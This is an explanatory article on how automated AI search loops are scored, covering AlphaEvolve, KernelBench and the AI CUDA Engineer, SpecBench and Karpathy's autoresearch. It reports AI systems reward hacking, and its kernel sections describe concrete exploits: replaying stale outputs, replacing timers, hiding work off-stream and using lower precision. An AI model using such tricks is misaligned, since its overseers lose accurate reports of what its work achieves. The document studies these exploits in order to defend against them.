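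Terence Tao, another co-author of the study, wrote in a November 2025 blog post about it that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the verification code. Some of these exploits relied on small tolerances.

Suppose the circle-packing evaluator has a tolerance of 0.0001. The radius of each of the 26 circles can then grow by 0.00005 without failing a check, which adds 0.0013 to the score without a better arrangement. AlphaEvolve's published improvement was in the third decimal place, so a tolerance this loose could produce an apparent improvement of similar size. This particular error is easy to correct, because shrinking every circle slightly makes the packing valid again.

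Other false solutions are far from any true one. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To find a counterexample, AlphaEvolve had to build a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve quickly put many of the points in almost the same place.

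An octagon is enough to show why this works. Put four vertices at the left end, at heights 0, 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003, and four at the same heights one unit to the right. Push the middle two at each end outwards by 10⁻¹⁰, so that the shape is properly convex. The distances from the bottom left vertex to the four on the right are then:

| Height of right-hand vertex | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
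| 0.00001 | 1.00000000015 |
| 0.00002 | 1.00000000030 |
| 0.00003 | 1.00000000045 |

An evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ treats all four distances as equal. The same is true for every other vertex, so the evaluator accepts this sliver as a counterexample. It can't be a real one, because if two left-hand vertices were each equidistant from all four right-hand vertices, those four points would lie on two different circles, and two different circles meet at no more than two points.

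A tighter tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because the search can squeeze the points closer together. Moving a point sideways by a small distance s changes its distance from a vertex one unit away by only about s²/2, so making the clusters ten times smaller makes the differences in distance about a hundred times smaller. The final evaluator divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so shrinking the clusters no longer helped. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distances, but none in which every vertex had four.

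### What happens between the sampled points

A leaky verifier that checks a function only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would accept cos(20πx) as positive everywhere. The function equals 1 at each of those points but falls to −1 halfway between them.

Numerical integration has the same weakness, since it estimates the area under a curve from a limited number of heights. On their first problem, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly well. They say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step size, which worked on similar problems. That restriction removes the hidden detail, but it also limits the search to a smaller set of functions.

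Sampling caused a subtler error in a problem about triangles in graphs. Graphs with more edges must contain more triangles, and the task was to find the lowest possible share of triangles for each share of edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, each plotted as one point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. The search was meant to minimize this area, and it soon produced one smaller than the area under the true curve.

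The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two correct points can pass beneath it. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, while one with two thirds of the edges must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway between these points, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve had chosen points that took full advantage of such gaps.

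(In another experiment, part of the evaluator was a weak language model, and AlphaEvolve exploited that too.)

### Exact arithmetic and worst-case scoring

Exact arithmetic removes the need for some tolerances. The circle-packing evaluator has to round when it takes a square root to compute the distance between two centers. It can avoid the square root by checking that (x1 − x2)² + (y1 − y2)² is at least (r1 + r2)². If the coordinates and radii are fractions, both sides are fractions too, so the computer can compare them exactly and the tolerance can be zero.

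Exact checking takes more computation. For a problem about functions and their frequencies, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast floating-point verifier and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. Exactness can also narrow the search. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which excluded some arrangements.

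When exact calculation is impractical, an evaluator can use interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of one rounded value. If the calculation puts the gap between two circles between −0.000001 and 0.000002, a cautious evaluator treats them as overlapping. This prevents it from accepting an invalid packing, though it may reject some valid ones.

The triangle problem needed a similarly cautious evaluator. The repaired version relied on two facts: removing edges never creates triangles, and increasing the share of edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times as much. In the example above, the first fact gives an upper limit of 0.222 for the halfway point and the second gives 0.25, so the evaluator uses 0.222. This is well above the true 0.119, but the search can now lower it only by supplying a better graph. With this score, AlphaEvolve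 converged on the correct curve.

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposes a path as a list of small shifts and turns. The evaluator starts with a shape that fills the corridor and cuts away every part that would hit a wall along the path. If it checked only the listed positions, it could miss parts of the sofa that pass through a wall between one position and the next. Tao and the other researchers therefore counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout.

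Suppose no point on the sofa travels more than 0.004 between consecutive listed positions. A point that starts 0.01 from the wall must stay inside, but one that starts 0.002 from the wall might cross it, so the evaluator removes that point. Larger gaps between positions now cause more of the sofa to be removed, so skipping over a collision no longer raises the score. Tao reports that on other problems AlphaEvolve could choose how finely to sample, as long as the score allowed for the resulting error.

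With this scoring, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible area for the flat sofa. It also designed a three-dimensional sofa for a corridor with two turns. After discarding some of the sofa, the evaluator could guarantee a volume of 1.81, and the researchers estimate the true volume at 1.84. Both figures are higher than the estimated volumes of the two earlier designs they compared it with, 1.74 and 1.77.

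A small tolerance can be safe if a theorem supports it. For the 593 touching spheres, AlphaEvolve minimised the total overlap. Once the overlap fell below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

### New algorithms or better settings

A valid record doesn't show whether the search found a new algorithm or just better settings for an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* using EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve (but not AlphaEvolve itself). Each run had 100 rounds on a mathematical or competitive-programming task.

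A standard optimiser tried 24 combinations of numerical settings on programs from the middle of mathematical runs, without changing the algorithm. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. The tuned program matched or beat the final best score of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. One run finished with a score of 0.521, but tuning a program from partway through it gave 0.886.

The search did more than tune numbers, because it had to find the mid-run programs. But on these tasks, the later rounds seem to have been a slow way to adjust numbers. This result may not apply to AlphaEvolve's runs, which can be much longer.

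Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model label each edit. Tuning was the most common kind, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score, with an odds ratio of 1.55. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

Whether the gain came from tuning matters little for a mathematical record, because a valid packing with a larger total is better however it was found. It matters more for claims that a system has discovered an algorithm and for comparisons between systems, since a program with more numbers to tune can score higher even if the search is no better.

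Some of the gains on the competitive-programming tasks came from overfitting to the public tests used in the search. When Pelleriti and colleagues scored the best programs on private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score had risen, but its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve's rose by 1,606. The comparison covered only 30 run-problem pairs, too few to rank the systems reliably. It still shows why a loop that writes general-purpose programs needs a held-out test, whereas a search for a single packing needs only a correct checker.

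### Practical results

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a better method for scheduling data-centre jobs, simplified a circuit for an AI chip without changing what the circuit does, and sped up training of the language model behind AlphaEvolve. They also used it to make code for AI models run faster, where the evaluator has to measure speed as well as check correctness.

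AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind (2026) says the system has since helped to solve some of Erdős's problems, improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem, and produced interpretable models in neuroscience.

One of AlphaEvolve's more interesting results was a pattern that its evaluator had not scored. In October 2025, a group of mathematicians used it to search for pairs of permutations (orderings of a set of cards) with a high d-invariant, which measures the complexity of the set of permutations lying between the two. An overnight run produced about 50 lines of Python. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of two, the program shrank to about five lines. Quanta Magazine reports that the group studied the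 short version and found that the permutations formed a high-dimensional cube, which none of them had been looking for.

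## GPU kernel generation: scoring code for correctness and speed

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, usually across thousands of parallel threads, and does one piece of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks do nearly all their arithmetic in kernels, so faster kernels make models cheaper to train and run. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a Python library that calls kernels experts have already tuned. Writing faster ones, usually in Nvidia's CUDA language, takes rare skill. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the FlashAttention kernel, which modern language models depend on, appeared five years after the Transformer design it speeds up.

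Much of the possible speedup comes from moving less data. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. If one kernel multiplies two matrices and a second sets the negative results to zero, the first writes the intermediate matrix to slow memory and the second reads it back. A "fused" kernel that does both steps avoids this transfer. Skipping needless arithmetic can save even more time. In one test, a language model had to write a kernel that multiplies an ordinary matrix by a diagonal one, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. Its kernel scaled each row instead of doing a full matrix multiplication, and ran 13 times faster than PyTorch.

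In principle, GPU kernel generation is well suited to an automated loop because the evaluator can check a kernel against the PyTorch code it replaces. It runs both on the same input, compares the outputs, and times the kernel to give it a graded score. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, gives these "verifiable rewards" as a reason the task suits automated training. But the evaluator can compare outputs only on the inputs it tries, and it often runs the kernel in the same process as the timer and the correct answers.

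### KernelBench

KernelBench has become the standard test for kernel-writing models. Its 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. The model receives PyTorch code and writes a replacement with custom kernels. Each task fixes the shape of the inputs, and the evaluator fills them with random numbers.

To check correctness, the evaluator runs the PyTorch version and the new kernel on five random inputs and checks that their outputs match within a tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025) gives this tolerance as 0.01. Some tolerance is necessary because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU changes the rounding. To measure speed, the evaluator runs each version three times as a warm-up and then times 100 runs. The speedup is PyTorch's mean time divided by the new kernel's, so a kernel that takes 1 millisecond where PyTorch takes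 2 scores 2×.

Ouyang and colleagues combine the two checks in a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for three of four tasks, with speedups of 0.8×, 1.3× and 2.4×. Its fast_0 is 75%, its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 25%. In early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks at the first attempt. On the short sequences, DeepSeek-R1's fast_1 rose from 36% to 72% over ten rounds of feedback from error messages and timings.

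To check whether five inputs are enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Every kernel that passed on five inputs passed on all 100, and every kernel that produced wrong values failed on all 100. This is good evidence that five inputs catch ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about kernels that a loop has selected for passing the five-input test. The extra inputs also came from the same random distribution as the first five.

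### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced a system that optimised kernels for all 250 tasks. According to *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a language model first translated the PyTorch code into a CUDA kernel that passed the correctness check. An evolutionary search then tried to make the kernel faster. In each round, the system gave several language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the models proposed four new ones. The system timed the proposals and kept an archive of working kernels, which it also used as examples for new tasks.

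Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and 1.34× on all 250. For a few operations, such as fused 3D convolutions, it reported speedups of 50× or more. It also published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

After Sakana published the kernels, other people tested them, and *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that these tests failed to confirm the speedups. Sakana issued a correction within two days of the announcement. In the statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, Sakana thanked a reader, @main_horse, for testing the kernels and said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

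*KernelBench v0.1*, a follow-up to KernelBench from the same Stanford group, the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common fault that fits this account. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from the same memory that held the reference answer. This can happen without deliberate tampering. Suppose the evaluator runs PyTorch, copies the answer elsewhere and releases the memory. The candidate allocates an output block of the same size and gets the one just released, which still contains the right numbers. If the candidate returns the block untouched, it passes the comparison and runs extremely fast.

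Such a kernel could also have spread through Sakana's search, which would have shown it to the language models as the fastest correct example.

### The hardened benchmark

Seven months later, much of the same team published a new benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran an updated version of their loop on KernelBench's 200 smaller tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some of the kernels that relied on loopholes had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50× to 120×.

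An average over 200 tasks is very sensitive to such kernels, since a single fake speedup of 100× raises it by about 0.5. A handful of bad tasks could therefore account for most of the difference. A median would hardly have moved, which is one reason Sakana's original median of 1.52× looked so much more modest than its headline results. (The two figures near 1.5× are different statistics on different sets of tasks, so their similarity doesn't vindicate the first.)

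Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting weights, and measures its running time in more than one way. It also tests the backward pass, which works out how to adjust a network's weights during training. KernelBench tests only the forward pass, which computes the network's output. On the new tasks, the loop achieved speedups of up to 2.5× for forward passes and smaller ones for backward passes. Because the tasks are different, these results don't provide a before-and-after comparison of the same kernels.

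The team also timed some winning kernels on input shapes that the search hadn't used. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on the new shapes, while those for a block of a ResNet image classifier kept their advantage. Tuning a kernel to one shape is a failure if the designers wanted a general-purpose kernel, but it can be acceptable for a company that runs the same shape billions of times.

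### How common the exploits are

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports one of the few counts of kernel exploits. Its checks, a mix of tests at run time and code review by a language model, rejected 589 submissions from an optimising agent, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
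| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Running work where the timer doesn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving outputs from the correctness check and replaying them | 67 | 1.6% |

The count excludes any exploits that the checks missed, and the language model may have rejected some legitimate kernels. The count also covers submissions rather than winners, and exploits should be more common among winners if a loop keeps the fastest of many candidates.

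### Stale and reused outputs

A kernel can return an old answer by picking up the reference answer from memory, as described above, or by computing the answer once and returning a saved copy on later calls. KernelBench's timing procedure can reward the second method because it repeats the same calculation 100 times.

To catch a kernel that returns the reference's answer left over in GPU memory, the evaluator can fill free memory with an obviously wrong value before each candidate runs, or run the candidate before the reference. To catch a kernel that reuses a result from an earlier run, it can change the input values before every timed run and check the outputs of some of those runs. An evaluator that checks correctness and speed in separate phases can miss a kernel that behaves differently in each.

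The Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends comparing a kernel's recorded time with the minimum the hardware allows, which can expose a false result even when the trick behind it is unknown. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so arithmetic sets the limit. A kernel with a recorded time below 0.138 milliseconds can't have done the work. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, any reported speedup above about 1.45× must be false.

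This would have exposed many 50× claims immediately, but it misses smaller cheats. A kernel that skipped a quarter of the work might take 0.15 milliseconds and stay above the limit. The limit also has to be based on the valid method that needs the least work, or it would rule out the legitimate shortcut for diagonal matrices.

### Work outside the timed region

GPU kernels run asynchronously. The main program puts a kernel in a queue, called a stream, and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer must wait for the GPU before it stops. If the timer waits only for the default stream and the candidate has put its work on another, the timer records little more than the kernel's launch time. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) notes that the later correctness check may still pass, because the work has finished by then.

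The evaluator can fix this by waiting for every stream on the device to finish before stopping the clock. Some candidates get around that by replacing the timing function, so *RealisticTritonBench* runs the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't reach. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, rejects any run in which the timing code can no longer be trusted.

Generated code can also move work into setup that runs before timing starts. *Omokage* (2026) treats this as reward hacking when it improves speed or score. It counts a fault as an ordinary correctness bug if the fault only makes the output wrong, without changing the amount of work per call. This distinction seems sensible for diagnosing a model's behaviour, but an evaluator should reject both.

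Even accurate timing can mislead if the task is tiny. On an H100, dozens of KernelBench's smaller tasks finished in microseconds, so kernel launch time could dominate the result. Suppose launching takes 0.010 milliseconds, and the work takes 0.003 milliseconds in one kernel and 0.001 in another. The second kernel does the work three times as fast, but the total times are 0.013 and 0.011 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.18×. The Stanford group enlarged the inputs so that tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One task, which sets negative numbers to zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

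### Inputs that hide missing computation

A kernel can leave out part of a calculation and still pass if the test inputs never exercise that part. For example, a task might multiply its inputs by two and then cap the results at 20. KernelBench normally draws inputs from a standard normal distribution, which practically never produces a number above 10, so a kernel without the cap would pass every time, even with dozens more inputs from that distribution.

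A large enough input would expose the missing cap, and some other distributions produce such inputs more often. The updated KernelBench can also draw from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, with about 23 in every million values above 10. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tests kernels on four input distributions hidden from the model.

Some tasks can be solved without doing the intended computation. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, so if a task asks for the average of its outputs for a list of 1,000 numbers, the answer is always 0.001. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 0.001 is correct for every input, and no choice of test data can catch it. Whether this is cheating depends on what the designers wanted. The kernel is a valid simplification of wasteful code, but it isn't evidence of the ability to write a fast softmax.

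The fix is to check, before the search begins, whether each task's reference output changes when the input does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 KernelBench tasks for constant outputs and similar faults. The Stanford group instead repaired most of the faulty tasks and kept some odd ones that resemble real use.

### Tolerances that are too loose

With a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes any task whose correct outputs are all smaller than 0.01. Some of the tasks METR removed had outputs in this range. Designers can catch this by scoring an all-zero output before the search starts, much as Weimer advises trying an empty program on the tests.

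A loose tolerance also rewards lower precision. Modern GPUs calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so a kernel can gain speed by converting its inputs to 16 bits, doing the work and converting the result back. The output has the right format but is slightly wrong. *The FM Agent* tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, and Lange and colleagues required a precision of 0.00001 when they translated code into kernels.

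Many companies deliberately run models at low precision, so too tight a tolerance would reject useful kernels. It is probably better to state the permitted precision in the task and let the baseline use it too. *KernelBench-Verified* corrects its PyTorch baseline for TF32, a reduced-precision format that speeds up matrix multiplication, so that a kernel can't score better just by using a format the baseline wasn't allowed to use.

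### Kernels that only call PyTorch

Some candidates pass both checks without containing a useful kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes candidates that called the original PyTorch operation and then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. Others defined a kernel but never used it.

A candidate that only calls PyTorch should have a speedup of about 1×. Because fast_1 counts any measured speedup above 1×, timing noise lets such a candidate pass roughly half the time. If a loop tries ten of them, the chance that at least one appears faster than PyTorch is about 99.9%.

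Code review can catch these cases. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied such a review to Sakana's published archive. For each of 59 tasks, the reviewer started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel and moved on to the next fastest if that kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch. The Stanford group still recommends that people inspect any high-scoring kernel, because new exploits keep appearing after it patches the old ones. With this inspection, the loop no longer runs entirely unattended.

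### Testing the kernel in a real training run

Even a correct kernel with an accurately measured speedup may be useless in practice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 KernelBench tasks, including normalisation layers and attention. An agent spent 100 steps improving each kernel's speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a full training workload and measured how quickly the model trained. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster than PyTorch in isolation but training with it failed or was no faster.

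By this definition, 73.8% of the optimisations were reward hacking. Without countermeasures, the rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

A kernel's speedup in isolation can disappear when it runs inside a full training step. Suppose a step takes 200 milliseconds and calls a normalisation layer 12 times, at 1 millisecond per call. The loop finds three alternative kernels that each take 0.4 milliseconds in isolation, a speedup of 2.5×. If the full gain carried over to the training step, each kernel would save 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 milliseconds per step.

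| Kernel | What happens in training | Step time | Training speedup | Share of expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | runs almost as fast as in isolation | 193.6 ms | 1.033× | 89% |
| B | needs its data rearranged, at 0.45 ms per call | 198.2 ms | 1.009× | 25% |
| C | discards values the backward pass needs, so recomputing them takes 0.8 ms per call | 202.4 ms | 0.988× | −33% |

The isolated score doesn't distinguish between these kernels. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, only C would count as reward hacking, although B loses three quarters of its gain. Even kernel A speeds up training by only 3%, because the layer takes up 6% of the training step.

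This makes the 73.8% figure hard to interpret. An honest kernel for an operation that takes 0.1% of the training time could barely change the total, so ordinary timing noise would cause it to be classified as hacking about half the time. Some of the reported hacking may therefore be real improvements to unimportant operations. A fairer measure would compare the milliseconds saved with the milliseconds expected, as in the last column. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by checking whether at least half the speedup survives. By that test, hacking fell from 55% to 32% as the agents rewrote themselves.

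Most of the apparent wins didn't make training faster. *RealisticTritonBench* avoids much of this problem by scoring kernels inside the complete framework from the start. But each evaluation then takes more computation, so the loop can try fewer candidates.

### Longer searches and larger programs

In the kernel experiments, the gap between success in isolation and success in training grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real gains and later ones increasingly exploit the measurement. (Their abstract calls the same figures the percentage of reward hacking, which isn't quite the same quantity, but the direction is clear.)

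They also tried having the agent review its own search for signs of cheating. Doing this after a randomly chosen 15% of steps reduced hacking from 78.5% to 61.5%, but doing it after 10% or 20% of steps brought no improvement. It's hard to see why only the middle setting would work, so chance may explain much of the benefit.

The main SpecBench experiments use 30 larger programming tasks instead of kernels to examine the effect of complexity. The agent sees tests of individual features, and the researchers then score its program on hidden tests that combine them. A database might pass separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows, then fail when a query does both. The researchers measure the gap between the share of visible tests passed and the share of hidden tests passed. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th percentile of this gap rose by about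 27 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had larger gaps than some large ones.

In one search, selection discarded the better program. An agent building a C compiler had written a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The loop selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

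More capable models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, while Ishibashi and colleagues found that stronger models exploited a circle-packing evaluator more often. The SpecBench gap also includes unintentional failures, and weaker models are more likely to build features that don't work together. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. The two findings could both be true if stronger models make fewer mistakes and are also better at finding faults in an evaluator.

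Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 for one database task, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed it for several other tasks.

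## Autoresearch: keeping any change that lowers a validation loss

Language models have no reference output to match, as GPU kernels do, so researchers usually score their training by the loss on a validation set, which measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't train on. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, built *autoresearch* (2026), a complete loop that uses this loss as its only score. An AI coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss falls. He expects about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

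The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. It must not edit `prepare.py`, because that file contains the data loading and the evaluation. A person writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`. The loop stores only the best version of `train.py` so far.

### Bits per byte

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1/16, its loss on that token is 4 bits. The score in autoresearch adds up these losses over the validation text and divides by the text's length in bytes:

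```
bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × total bytes)
```

(Training code normally uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.)

Loss per token would be misleading when two models split the text into tokens differently. Suppose model A splits 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 4 bits each. Model B has a larger vocabulary and splits the same text into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 4.8 bits. B looks worse per token, but it is the better predictor because its total loss is 960 bits, or 0.96 bits per byte, while A's is 1,000 bits, or 1.00 per byte. The fixed file also sets the tokenizer, so this matters mostly to people who adapt the project.

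### The two-day run

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran for two days, tried 700 changes and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the search used a 12-layer model and the larger one had 24 layers. The larger model had taken 2.02 hours to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and took 1.80 hours after the changes.

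The 24-layer result is better evidence than any loss recorded during the search, because that model was not used to choose the changes. But it shows only that the 20 changes together reduced training time, and several of them could have had no effect.

Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the established practice of automating the search for settings and network designs. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. But the search policy is very simple and can get stuck. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), Karpathy's loop started at 1.0069 bits per byte and levelled off near 0.9767 after about 255 experiments. The paper's search method reached 0.9342 with the same five-minute limit. The comparison shows only one run of each method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

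### What the fixed file and the time limit protect

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses autoresearch as a test task. The instructions forbid the agent from changing the time budget, sequence length, number of evaluation tokens, data loader or scoring function in `prepare.py`. Without this rule, an agent could lower its score by choosing easier validation text or overcounting the bytes. The time budget stops it from training for longer.

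This protection has gaps because the rule is an unenforced instruction and the score comes from running `train.py`, the file the agent edits. In nanochat, the Karpathy project that autoresearch simplifies, the scoring function gives the model each passage along with the correct next tokens, and the model's own code returns the losses. A model edited to return zeros would get a perfect score. Calculating the losses in the fixed file would prevent that, but a faulty change to the attention pattern could still let the model see later tokens while predicting earlier ones. The evaluator can catch this by altering the end of a passage and checking that the predictions for the beginning stay the same.

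The five minutes also exclude start-up and compilation, so an agent could gain by moving work there, as some kernel generators did.

A different fault appeared in an independent run described in an account published by O'Reilly. Over 40 experiments, the agent kept nine changes and lowered the validation loss by 5.9%, then stopped making progress. The logs showed that a linter, a program that tidies code, had been changing a learning rate in `train.py` from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The recorded losses were correct for the code that ran, but the loop attributed them to different code. Saving a copy of the file as the training process reads it would expose the mismatch.

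The five-minute limit makes experiments comparable on one machine, but the loop doesn't measure how designs perform in longer training. Suppose design A has a validation loss of 1.00 after five minutes and 0.91 after eight hours, while design B has losses of 1.01 and 0.82. The loop rejects B, even though it is much better after eight hours. In the O'Reilly run, the agent reduced the model from eight layers to seven. This change may help only in short runs, because a smaller model gets through more text in five minutes.

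Karpathy proposes testing the most promising ideas on larger and larger models. The 24-layer test was one such step, though a model that trains in two hours is still tiny.

### Seven hundred changes that do nothing

Training the same code twice gives slightly different losses, partly because each run starts from random weights. Suppose the standard deviation of this noise is 0.001 bits per byte, and an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect. On average, the best of the 700 will look about 3.1 standard deviations better than the mean, an apparent gain of 0.0031. A single run has about a one in a thousand chance of doing that well by luck, so the result would look convincing to someone who didn't know about the other 699.

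A loop that keeps every record-setting change will keep several useless ones by chance. If no change has any real effect, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 700 changes, these chances add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about 6.1, so the loop would keep about six useless changes on average. It would keep fewer if most changes did harm, and more if some were large improvements, because each large improvement replaces a lucky record with a typical score that is easier to beat. A loop that keeps 20 changes may therefore have found fewer than 20 improvements.

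Karpathy noted that some of autoresearch's gains did not reproduce in a later session. One of them came from changing the random seed to 137. The seed is in the file that the agent edits, so the agent could search for lucky seeds. Participants in ECDSA.Fail, a public circuit-design challenge, did something similar on purpose. The test inputs depended on a hash of the submission, and participants could change the hash without changing the circuit. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) reports that 19 of 400 accepted submissions only changed the hash in this way, and recommends drawing the inputs after submission.

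A lucky score also makes the loop more likely to reject real improvements later. If the stored best score is 3.1 standard deviations better than its code's average, a change that improves the average by one standard deviation has only about a 2% chance of beating it in a single run. If the loop reran the old code for each comparison, the chance would be 76%.

### Repeated runs and a required margin

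With fresh comparisons, a useless change beats the old code half the time. Zanolini and Le tested this on a small model on a Mac, using a change that only renamed a variable. A one-run check accepted it 8 times in 20. The noise in their runs was around 0.04 bits per byte, which is more than the total gain in some overnight autoresearch sessions. But the standard version running on an H100 may be much less noisy.

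Repeating the runs solves this problem only if the loop also requires a minimum improvement (the margin). The table assumes normally distributed noise and 700 useless changes. It gives the margin and the real improvement in standard deviations of a single run.

| Runs of each version | Required margin | Useless changes accepted | Chance of accepting a real improvement of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 350 | 92% |
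| 3 | none | 350 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 168 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 77 | 89% |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 98% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 84% |

Using three runs instead of one makes the false gains smaller, but half of the useless changes still pass if there is no margin. Eight runs and a margin of 1.5 let through only about one useless change, but they also reject 16% of the real improvements and require 16 training runs per change, which take 80 minutes on one GPU.

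Testing in two stages takes less time. The loop can first compare one run of each version with a margin of 1, which about 168 useless changes pass. It then retests the changes that passed, using eight new runs of each version and the same margin, and about four useless changes remain. Testing the useless changes this way takes about 4,100 runs instead of 11,200. The second stage must exclude the first-stage results, because the changes that passed the first stage were selected for good luck.

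The agent's code can also affect the noise. Zanolini and Le measured recipes whose standard deviations ranged from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte. With three runs of each version and the margin they used, a useless change has a 16% chance of acceptance if it is as noisy as the old code, and a 26% chance if it is twice as noisy. A loop with a fixed margin therefore tends to favour noisier training recipes.

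Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a stricter version of the loop. Agents tried to get a small GPT model to a validation loss of 3.28 in fewer training steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on seeds it couldn't change and get an average loss below 3.27859. The chance of passing by luck was about one in a thousand. Prime Intellect added these rules after agents in earlier experiments varied the number of samples until they passed the statistical test.

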